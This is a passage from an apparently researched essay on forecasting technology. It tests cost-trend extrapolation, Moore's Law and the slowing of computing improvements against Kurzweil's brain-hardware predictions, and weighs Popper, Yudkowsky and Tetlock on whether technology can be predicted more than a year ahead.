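| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | About 330 times cheaper | Factor of 3.5 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 times cheaper | Factor of 1.7 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 3.7 times dearer | Factor of 2.4 |
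| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | 1.1 times dearer | Factor of 1.3 |

A baseline that predicts no change would have failed badly for transistors, because the forecast change is far larger than the typical error. For crude oil, the baseline would have done about as well as the trend.

Three sources of energy show how differently costs can behave. In 1956 solar cells cost $256 for each watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price was 82 cents, about 2,330 times lower. The price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled after the first commercial plants opened. (A drift of +0.13 would imply a much larger rise over twenty years. The estimate uses only the first and last costs in a series, so one unusually cheap early plant or expensive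 late one can distort it.)

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) contrasts commodities with technologies because there is no obvious reason for a commodity such as coal to get steadily cheaper. Fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal, so the price of coal would set a floor on that cost even if engineers learned to build the plants for almost nothing. Farmer and Lafond also mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten in a century. Steady exponential improvement is therefore common among manufactured products but far from universal.

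Nuclear power became more expensive over time, which shows that new, manufactured technologies do not always get cheaper. Extrapolating from past costs would also have been more accurate than the specialists' forecasts, which for several decades were too low by a factor of about three for US nuclear power. The costs of earlier plants gave no reason to expect the savings that the industry kept promising.

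As well as hindcasting, Farmer and Lafond forecast the future price of solar modules. They expected it to keep falling by roughly 10 per cent a year, with about a 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Without autocorrelation, the same formula puts that chance at only about 1 per cent. Their trend implies a price of about 30 cents a watt in 2023, in 2013 dollars. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches that uses solar power as a comparison, put the 2023 price at 31 cents in 2023 dollars, which is somewhat less in 2013 dollars. The trend was therefore very close after ten years, and the method could not have been adjusted to fit the later prices. However, the two papers may have used different price series, and one success proves little.

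### A worked example for computing

The same formula can estimate the uncertainty in a hardware forecast like Kurzweil's. As an illustration, a hypothetical forecaster in 1999 has price-performance figures for computing for every year since 1939, whereas Kurzweil had only a few dozen machines to plot. She wants to know how much computing a dollar will buy in 2023, Kurzweil's date for brain-level hardware. She has m = 60 past changes and a lead time of τ = 24 years, and she assumes a doubling time of 1.2 years, which is a drift of 0.58 a year.

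Farmer and Lafond have no series for calculations per dollar, so K has to come from related hardware. Hard disk drives improved at exactly this rate, with K = 0.32. The variance is then

0.32² × (24 + 24²/60) = 0.1024 × 33.6 ≈ 3.4

and the standard deviation is about 1.9 in log units, or a factor of a little over six. That sounds like a large error, but over the same period the trend itself comes to twenty doublings, an improvement of about a million times.

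A forecaster can convert an error in log price into an error in the date by dividing it by the drift, the average yearly change in log price. If computing is 1.9 log units behind the trend and improves by 0.58 log units a year, it reaches any fixed value about 3.2 years late. This is an approximation, since the rate of improvement could change in the meantime.

| Source of K | K | Error in the date, independent shocks | Error in the date, θ = 0.63 |
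|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Hard disk drives | 0.32 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Memory chips | 0.38 | 3.8 years | 5.2 years |

These are single standard deviations, and a range that holds about 95 per cent of the time needs two. With the noise level of hard disks and the correction for autocorrelation, two standard deviations are nearly nine years on either side, so the hardware could arrive at any time from about 2014 to 2032.

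Kurzweil's figure for the improvement between 2005 and 2023, a factor of 11,200, allows a rough check. A steady doubling time of 1.2 years would have given a factor of about 33,000, three times too high. In natural log units that error is 1.1, less than the standard deviation of about 1.5 that the forecast-error formula gives for eighteen years. Kurzweil's accelerating formula was about twenty times too high, an error of 3.0, or roughly two standard deviations. The slowdown after 2005 was therefore within the normal range of error for a forecast of steady exponential growth, but it was a serious miss for a forecast that assumed acceleration.

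The band covers only the price of computing, assuming that the same process continues. It leaves out the thousandfold gap between Kurzweil's two estimates for the brain. That gap is 6.9 in natural log units, almost four times the standard deviation for 24 years of hardware progress.

### Models compared with expert estimates

The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask specialists. In the formal version, called expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of likely costs as well as a best guess. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on six energy technologies. They collected experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs, used Moore's law and Wright's law to produce forecasts from the data available at various earlier dates, and compared both sets with the actual costs.

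The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs much more often. The experts were therefore overconfident as well as less accurate. Experts showed the same tendency in the forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues collected, mostly giving narrower ranges than the models.

But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because the same policies lowered several of the costs. The comparison is still a fair argument for starting from the trend when forecasting a product's cost. Experts may still add something, since a specialist who had foreseen the new policies could have corrected the trend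 in the right direction.

### Weaknesses in the data

The technologies in these studies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their own series, which come from published studies of falling costs, probably have a strong sample bias. Decades-long cost records tend to cover products that succeeded, because a promising device that nobody could make cheaper after its fifth year usually disappears from the market and never enters a database. This survivorship bias makes trends look more reliable than they would have seemed to someone choosing among new technologies at the time.

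Farmer and Lafond made the selection stricter by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, because the costs of those 13 had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This suited their aim of studying improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the complete record. A forecaster halfway through a series wouldn't know whether the technology would end up on the list. The bias matters less for computing than for a new invention, because computing had already been improving for a century by 1999. It could still make the error band too narrow, since the band comes from technologies whose trends mostly continued.

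Most of the records are also short, covering between 10 and 25 years. The number of test forecasts rises roughly with the square of a record's length, so a few long series supply a disproportionate share of them. Based on the lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, a single series, for milk production in the United States, supplied 1,270 of their 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth. They found that giving each technology equal weight made no important difference to the results, but weighting cannot make up for missing years. Only six of the 53 series are long enough for even one hindcast 24 years ahead, and only five for one 30 years ahead, the lead time of Kurzweil's 1999 forecast. Those five do include transistors and memory chips, which are relevant to his forecast. The forecasts from each series also overlap heavily, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials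 would.

Unit cost is also a crude measure, because products change over time. A transistor in a modern chip is very different from the separate component that engineers soldered onto boards in the 1950s, and a television today does more than one from 1960. Better data might show more regular trends, so these measurement problems probably make extrapolation look less reliable than it is, but selecting technologies that survived has the opposite effect.

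Trends also break. Farmer and Lafond's data contained several breaks, but they argue that these were not large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts on average. Someone forecasting a single technology can't rely on that average, and a break can last about two decades, as it did for rockets. Terzi and Nicoli collected the costs of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, during the race to the Moon. It then rose slightly and stayed nearly level until the early 1990s. Extending the 1960s trend to 1990 would have produced a forecast of about a ninth of the actual cost. The cost later fell again, faster from around 2010, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket, and was $3,868 by 2025.

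Terzi and Nicoli also ran a hindcast, fitting Wright's law to launches up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years using several guesses for how fast total payload would grow. Actual prices stayed within the best forecast's margin of error until 2023, but they generally fell more than the method predicted. The forecasts were wrong largely because payload growth differed from the assumed rates. Yearly payload grew by about 4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31 per cent a year since 2020. Extending a trend can therefore miss sudden improvements as well as long pauses.

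Tests on computing alone are rarer and usually shorter. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes one by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's Law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. In their comparisons, Moore's Law was less accurate than predator-prey equations from ecology, in which two quantities affect each other's growth. An exponential trend is a sensible place to start, but it isn't always the best available forecast. Four years is also too short to test a method for dating events decades away.

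The rate of improvement may also not be constant over very long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite their earlier finding that information technologies had improved faster than exponentially over long spans. This finding partly supports the upward bend in Kurzweil's century-long graph, but not the further acceleration he expected after 2000.

These researchers tested forecasts of costs, not of milestones such as human-level AI. Farmer and Lafond came closest by calculating when solar modules would become cheaper than an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and did not get cheaper on average. At a drift of −0.10 a year, solar modules close a threefold gap in about eleven years, which gives even odds of overtaking the rival by 2024. That event depends only on price, whereas Kurzweil's milestone also requires software, for which these studies have no price series to extend.

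## Moore's Law and other trends that held or broke

Moore's Law, the most famous trend in technology, began as a published forecast of how many components a chip would hold by a certain date, so anyone can compare it with what followed.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, but only up to a point, because larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect. In 1965 components were cheapest on chips that held about 50. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

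Moore also had evidence besides the trend line. With the precision engineers already had, 250,000 components would fit in a square inch of silicon, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He concluded that existing optical methods could make such a chip.

Moore's 1965 forecast was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in ten years instead of the ten he forecast, which gives about half the number of components he expected. Moore's own review, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), was more favorable, but it used a slightly different metric. It plotted the most complex chips on sale, which have at least as many components as the most economical chip, the subject of the 1965 forecast.

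By then Moore had co-founded Intel, and he no longer simply extended the line. He divided the growth since 1959 among three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer designs that wasted less of the surface:

20 × 32 × 100 ≈ 65,000

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and the lines on them to keep getting finer. Those two trends alone would have produced a doubling every 1.7 years. But the best memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. He suggested that growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

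Moore's 1975 rule that the number of components on a chip would double every two years has held up well. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, it gives about 1.5 trillion for 2024. The B200 processor, introduced that year by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has 208 billion transistors. That is about a seventh of the forecast, or one doubling every 2.3 years. Yearly doubling would have given a number about 180 million times too high. Moore's graph showed little sign that growth would slow from that yearly rate, but he predicted the slowdown by examining what had caused the growth and how much of each cause was left.

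### What kept pace and what did not

People often use "Moore's Law" for any improvement in computers. Before about 2005 this did little harm, because chips were becoming faster and cheaper as well as more complex. Since then these measures have improved at different rates. The clock speeds in the table come from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007). The prices come from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extends Nordhaus's work to 2022. The table converts Coyle and Hampton's yearly rates from base-10 logarithms into doubling times.

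| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1 year (1959–75) | 2.3 years (1975–2024) |
| Clock speed | 2.5 years (1990s to early 2000s) | Stalled from about 2006 |
| Computing per dollar, ordinary processors | 1.5 years (2000–05) | 3.4 years (2005–15), then about 21 years (2015–22) |
| Computing per dollar, graphics processors | 2.1 years (2006–15) | 3.7 years (2015–22) |

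Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. It stalled because of heat. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. If capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and clock speed rises by 1.4, each transistor uses

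0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

times as much power. Twice as many transistors then give off the same heat as before. This is Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, and it gave chip makers extra speed at no cost in heat. It ended around 2004, when they could no longer lower the voltage in step with size, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With V fixed, the result is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1, so the heat from each square centimetre doubles.

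Manufacturers responded by putting several processing cores on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. According to Coyle and Hampton, after 2015 the cost of running many tasks at once still halved every six or seven years, but the cost of running one demanding numerical task at high speed rose. The 21-year figure in the table is an average of results as different as these.

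Chips have continued to become more energy-efficient. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the leading AI chips double their computing per watt about every two years. But power per chip has risen. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's best data-centre chips drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025.

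The decline in cost per transistor appears to have slowed sharply. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the cost halved every 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the price of Nvidia's recent GB300 at about 5.5 times that of its P100 from 2016, after inflation. The number of transistors rose from about 15 billion to 208 billion, so the price per transistor fell only about 2.5-fold in nine years. The comparison is rough because the price includes memory and Nvidia's large profit margin.

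Even the transistor count now depends on joining chips together. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at once. Nvidia's largest designs had nearly filled that area, so in 2024 the company began building its main AI processors from two pieces of silicon. Between the P100 and the B200, the number of transistors per processor doubled every 2.1 years, but the number on each piece of silicon doubled only every 2.9 years. Moore suggested in 1965 that building large systems from separate smaller chips might be cheaper.

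### Why Moore's Law lasted

Transistors could shrink a long way before reaching physical limits and, unlike most machines, a switch can do the same job at a thousandth of its former size. The lines on a chip were about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 and 5 in 1975, and Moore saw no basic obstacle to narrowing them to about 1 micrometre. Engineers have since made them far narrower than that.

Demand for chips paid for the work that kept Moore's Law going. Moore argued in 1975 that manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as it was worth the money. As chips got cheaper, people found new uses for them, and sales paid for the next factories. AI now adds to that demand. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needs of large models double every six to ten months.

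The industry also turned the forecast into a target. Intel's company history page, *Moore's Law*, calls the forecast the principle that would guide chip development. From the 1990s, chip makers published a shared roadmap of the improvements they would need and when they would need them. A smaller transistor requires new printing machines, materials and design software, usually from different companies. A supplier misses sales if it is ready two years too early or too late, so they all gain from working to the same date.

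But the roadmap can't fully explain the trend, because the number of components on a chip had been growing exponentially for about three decades before the roadmap existed. Coordination also failed to keep clock speeds rising, though the same companies badly wanted to raise them. The trend therefore seems to have required components that could still be made smaller, while money and coordination determined how quickly the industry shrank them.

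A shared target makes a trend steadier. When progress falls behind, companies hire more engineers, and when it runs ahead, they can save money. They therefore make up for some of the bad years, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's model the effect of a bad year is permanent. This makes the steadiness of Moore's Law weak evidence about trends that nobody coordinates. Brain science, for example, has no shared timetable for making the necessary discoveries by a certain year.

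Trends can still last for decades without coordination. Solar modules had no comparable roadmap, yet Farmer and Lafond estimate that their price fluctuated less around its trend from year to year than the price of transistors did. Transistor prices fell much faster, and were steadier only relative to that rate of decline. The roadmap controlled transistor prices less directly than transistor size, so these estimates are only a weak test of what coordination achieved.

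Many people have predicted the end of Moore's Law too early. Kurzweil expected it by 2020, but chip makers were still raising transistor counts in 2024. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead, referring to how much performance a buyer gets for the same money. The number of transistors in Nvidia's main AI processor more than doubled in the next two years, but the price per transistor supports his claim better.

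### Kurzweil's curve against independent data

Kurzweil's curve concerns computing per dollar, so Nordhaus provides a better test than transistor counts do. He collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. For the early machines he used the time they took to add, and for later ones standard sets of programs, linking the tests into one series. (Nordhaus says that Moore's revised forecast was a doubling every 18 months, but Moore's paper gives two years.)

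| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Almost no improvement |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

These figures support Kurzweil's claim of roughly yearly doubling around 2001, but not the smooth acceleration he described for the years since 1910. Nordhaus finds that growth began abruptly around 1944. It then slowed for three decades before speeding up again.

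Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months is slightly shorter than the low end of that range. Computing power per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Three years of data is too little to establish the long-run rate.

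The result also depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. Storing a number in more bits makes it more precise. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI programs work well with 16 or fewer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations at a chip's theoretical peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared several ways of counting for the same family of Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025. Their yearly growth rates, which use prices not adjusted for inflation, convert to the following doubling times.

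| What a dollar buys | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations | 2.5 years |
| 64-bit operations, on chips with few circuits for them | 14 years |
| Data moved to and from memory each second | 9 years |

The 16-bit count is the most relevant to AI, though slow memory can keep a chip well below its peak. Much of the gain came from a design change in 2017, when Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* treats their contribution as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues include it and get a doubling time of 1.4 years for a chip's 16-bit speed, without accounting for price.

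Using fewer bits per number has also made chips faster, since halving the bits usually doubles the number of operations per second. Nvidia's newest chips work with as few as 4 bits, so only two more halvings are possible. This source of growth is running out, much as the gains Moore attributed to clever packing were in 1975.

### A brain for $1,000 by 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 device would match the brain's computing ability in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, quotes the timeline at the back of the book as giving a higher price, $4,000 in 1999 dollars (about $6,000 in 2019 dollars). The quoted timeline puts the brain's computing ability at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the same estimate as in the 2001 essay.

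| Hardware and what counts as a calculation | Calculations per second | Times too few |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 iMac Pro, 2019, one per clock step | 3 × 10⁹ | 7 million |
| iMac Pro at over $10,000, 2019, peak arithmetic | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1,800 |
| $1,000 of computing at late-2017 prices | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 600 |
| $1,000 in 2023, Kurzweil's own figure | 1.35 × 10¹⁴ | 150 |
| $1,000 of AI chips, late 2025, 16-bit operations | 9 × 10¹³ | 230 |
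| The same chips, operations on single bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |

The iMac Pro figures come from the blog post. The clock-speed figure is misleading because a modern processor does thousands of operations in each clock cycle. The late-2017 price of 3 cents for a billion operations per second comes from HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation*. The last two rows follow from Epoch AI's average for late 2025.

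The claim failed on every count in the table, even the last, which is far too generous because a 16-bit operation involves much more computation than a single-bit one. Spending $6,000 at the late-2017 price would still have fallen short by a factor of about 100. If the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys doubled every sixteen months from Kurzweil's own figure for 2023, it would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ in about 2033. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 brings that date forward by about a year.

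A defender could instead use Kurzweil's estimate for an economical simulation of the brain, about 2 × 10¹³, which $1,000 already bought in late 2017. It is a reasonable estimate of what a machine needs, but it isn't the number in the 1999 timeline.

Computing kept getting cheaper, but growth in computing per dollar didn't accelerate as Kurzweil's forecast required. HumanProgress puts the price of a billion operations per second at $956 in 2000, in 2018 dollars, so the fall to 3 cents implies that computing per dollar doubled about every 1.2 years. Reaching the brain estimate by 2019 from that starting point required a doubling about every nine months. Kurzweil had already moved the date for brain-level hardware to 2023 in his 2001 essay.

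### Trends that broke

Clock speed is the clearest example of a broken trend in computing. The typical machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 182 million steps per second in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. At that rate of growth, computers would have reached about 150 billion steps per second by 2019, but the iMac Pro in the blog post ran at 3.2 billion.

Engineers could see this coming a few years ahead, if Luu remembers the period correctly. The power formula gave them good reason to expect it, since it shows what happens when voltage stops falling. The graph of past speeds gave no warning. But many early predictions of the end of Moore's Law also rested on real physical obstacles, and engineers found ways around them. Knowing about an obstacle helps a forecaster see where a trend might stop, but not whether someone will get around it.

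The trend in aircraft speed broke earlier. The world record was 204 kilometres per hour in 1913 and 3,331 in 1965, a doubling about every 13 years. Extending that trend to 2025 gives about 84,000 kilometres per hour, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The record for a crewed jet is still 3,530 kilometres per hour, set by a Lockheed SR-71 in 1976. Airliners stopped getting faster even sooner. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed of today's airliners.

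Engineers in the 1960s knew most of the reasons why aircraft speeds would stop rising. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and at three times that speed friction heats the aircraft's skin to several hundred degrees. Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the last. On a 6,000-kilometre flight, doubling the speed from 900 to 1,800 kilometres per hour saves more than three hours, but doubling it again saves less than two. Britain and France still built Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and the United States funded a faster rival until Congress ended the funding in 1971. So well-informed people disagreed about whether the trend would continue, although the case against it was already strong.

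Trends can also break upwards, as the trend in computing speed did around 1944. In Nordhaus's data, the typical calculator of 1900–1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and speeds had been rising by about 2.4 per cent a year. A forecaster who extended that rate would have expected machines about 130 times as fast as a person by the early 2000s. The typical machine of 2000–2006 was about 839 billion times as fast. Someone who knew in 1939 that vacuum tubes could switch thousands of times faster than gears and relays had good reason to expect a jump, but could not have predicted its timing from the record of calculators.

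## The claim that nobody can predict more than a year ahead

Surprises like the jump in computing speed around 1944 raise a more general doubt about the 2029 date. Perhaps nobody can forecast technology more than about a year ahead, whatever graph they use. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a well-known source of this idea. He wrote that people can rarely predict with confidence when major technical developments will happen "beyond a one- or two-year horizon".

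Yudkowsky was writing only about the timing of breakthroughs. He thought people could sometimes say useful things about a breakthrough's consequences, whenever it came. The results of the political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments contradict the broader claim that nobody can predict anything of interest beyond a year. Defenders of that claim can appeal to the tournaments, to the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that future knowledge is unpredictable, or to stories about scientists who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs, but these are good support for narrower claims.

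### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper published his argument in 1957 in *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict its course, as Marxists claimed to do. Vaden Masrani, a critic of long-range forecasts about humanity, quotes the argument in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The argument's main steps are as follows.

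1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper considered the second step decisive, arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could work out today the theory she will discover next year would already have discovered it. Popper later gave a formal proof, and credited the technique to a conversation with or letter from Alan Turing in about 1950.

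The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example in his 1981 book *After Virtue*, and credits it to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To explain, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself. MacIntyre had already defended the general view that nobody can predict human affairs in the way physicists predict physical ones in a 1972 lecture, *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*.

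The example works because the forecaster describes the invention by its design. He could instead have predicted that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that now requires ten people. That forecast requires no idea of a wheel, and his friend could check it later. Kurzweil could likewise forecast cheaper computing without knowing which device would replace the transistor. Even his Turing-test forecast describes a machine by what it can do, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out.

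The argument is stronger against the step from computing power to intelligence. A forecaster needs some idea of what knowledge is missing to estimate how long it will take to find. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that scientists would get most of it from brain scans. The methods behind today's language models include ideas that nobody had published by then, so he could not have estimated when they would be found.

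Popper's argument also can't support a one-year limit, because if it rules out predicting a discovery thirty years ahead, it rules out predicting next month's as well. Popper said that he had refuted only predictions of history that depend on new knowledge, and that social scientists could still predict that certain developments would happen under certain conditions.

Anders Sandberg, who studied long-range futures at Oxford, discussed where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" in *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. He also discussed how researchers might study the long-run future with falsifiable claims, meaning ones that evidence could contradict. The best reply to Popper is that a complete science of history may be impossible, but a forecaster doesn't need one if her claims are specific enough to be proven wrong. A forecast of the price of computing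 meets that standard because actual prices can contradict it.

Masrani was responding to Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem. Masrani replied that climate scientists use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasters use trends, which stop. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061 because gravity will still work the same way. But someone who sees that a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two can't conclude that the child will be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

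Masrani is right that laws and trends differ, and aircraft speeds are a good example of a trend that stopped. But a forecaster only needs to know how often such trends break within ten or twenty years, and hindcasts give at least a rough answer. Climate forecasts also depend partly on human inventions, because future warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit. Climate scientists deal with this by making a separate forecast for each level of emissions, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed.

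Kurzweil could likewise forecast what $1,000 will buy if the doubling time stays at sixteen months. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a paper on Popper and forecasts like Kurzweil's, places speculation about the Singularity on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and "prophecy". A technological prediction states what people must do to get a certain result, while a prophecy states what will happen anyway. Kurzweil's 2026 statement about AGI is much closer to prophecy than a conditional price forecast would be.

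### Breakthroughs that insiders failed to foresee

Yudkowsky argues from history instead of logic. In 1901, he writes, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he directed the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".

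According to Yudkowsky, people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something. They feel the same way whether the solution is fifty years off or two, so the estimate contains little information about the date. Most people are also in a worse position to predict than Fermi or the Wrights, since progress depends on what the best-informed people know and everyone else knows less. He adds that experts judge a problem by the tools they have at the time. In 2017 he guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier.

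The stories are weaker evidence than they appear. Wright made his remark after a discouraging season of glider tests, and he told the story in 1908, after he had become famous. Fermi's 90 per cent means he gave the chain reaction a 10 per cent chance. If he was well calibrated, one in ten of the things he rated that unlikely would happen, so a single case can't show that his judgment was poor.

Rutherford could not have considered uranium fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered only at the end of 1938. He was judging the methods he knew, and those never did produce useful energy. His mistake resembles the problem with the wheel, since the breakthrough depended on a discovery that nobody had made. Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read about Rutherford's speech and soon worked out that a chain reaction might release the energy. But he didn't know which element would sustain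 one, so he had no good way to predict when it would happen.

Yudkowsky also chose these cases because the insiders were wrong. A fair test would include every time an insider said "fifty years", including the times when it was true. He acknowledges that people were also saying it sixty years before he wrote, but answers that a forecast has no value if people make it equally often before near and distant events. He is right, and the matter could be settled by collecting many forecasts and checking whether people give higher probabilities to the events that do happen.

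Yudkowsky tried a test of this kind at a conference, where most of the famous AI researchers on a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a word such as "it" refers to. Programs were getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 per cent.

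Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of how fast AI would progress. A paper soon reported scores of up to 70 per cent, and he suspected that the panellist was getting nervous. But the forecast held, because programs did not pass 80 per cent until 2019, after the two years were up. So an expert had made a correct two-year forecast of a measured score in a fast-moving field, although the same forecast for three years would have failed.

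Yudkowsky is on firmer ground about dates. Even someone who knew the exact odds of a breakthrough might be unable to date it. If the chance is p in every year, the chance that the breakthrough comes within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

Suppose the chance of the breakthrough is 5 per cent each year. There is then an even chance that it comes within about 13.5 years, a one-in-ten chance that it comes within about 2, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than about 45. The chance that it comes within 30 years, the lead time of Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, is 79 per cent. So a forecaster could have good reason to think an event will probably happen within thirty years and still have no idea which year. Kurzweil would answer that the chance isn't constant, because it rises sharply when computing reaches the threshold, but then his date is only as reliable as his estimate of the threshold.

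### The one-year mark in Tetlock's tournaments

In his first large study, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. His 2005 book on the results became famous for the claim that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show this. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that assumed leaders, policies and economic indicators would change about as often as before, but that rule is much harder to beat than random guessing.

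Accuracy in the study did fall towards chance as the lead time grew. But Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at a grant-making foundation, looked up the scores while researching *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found that accuracy at three to five years had declined less than he had assumed from hearing the claim. He also quotes Tetlock as saying there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Such evidence could hardly have existed in 2005, because only a few of the study's ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones.

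The best evidence for a limit at one year comes from Tetlock's next project. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that their Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers online and won easily, even against intelligence analysts, partly by putting the most accurate 2 per cent, the superforecasters, in teams.

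The project measured accuracy with AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every event that happened above every event that didn't scores 1.

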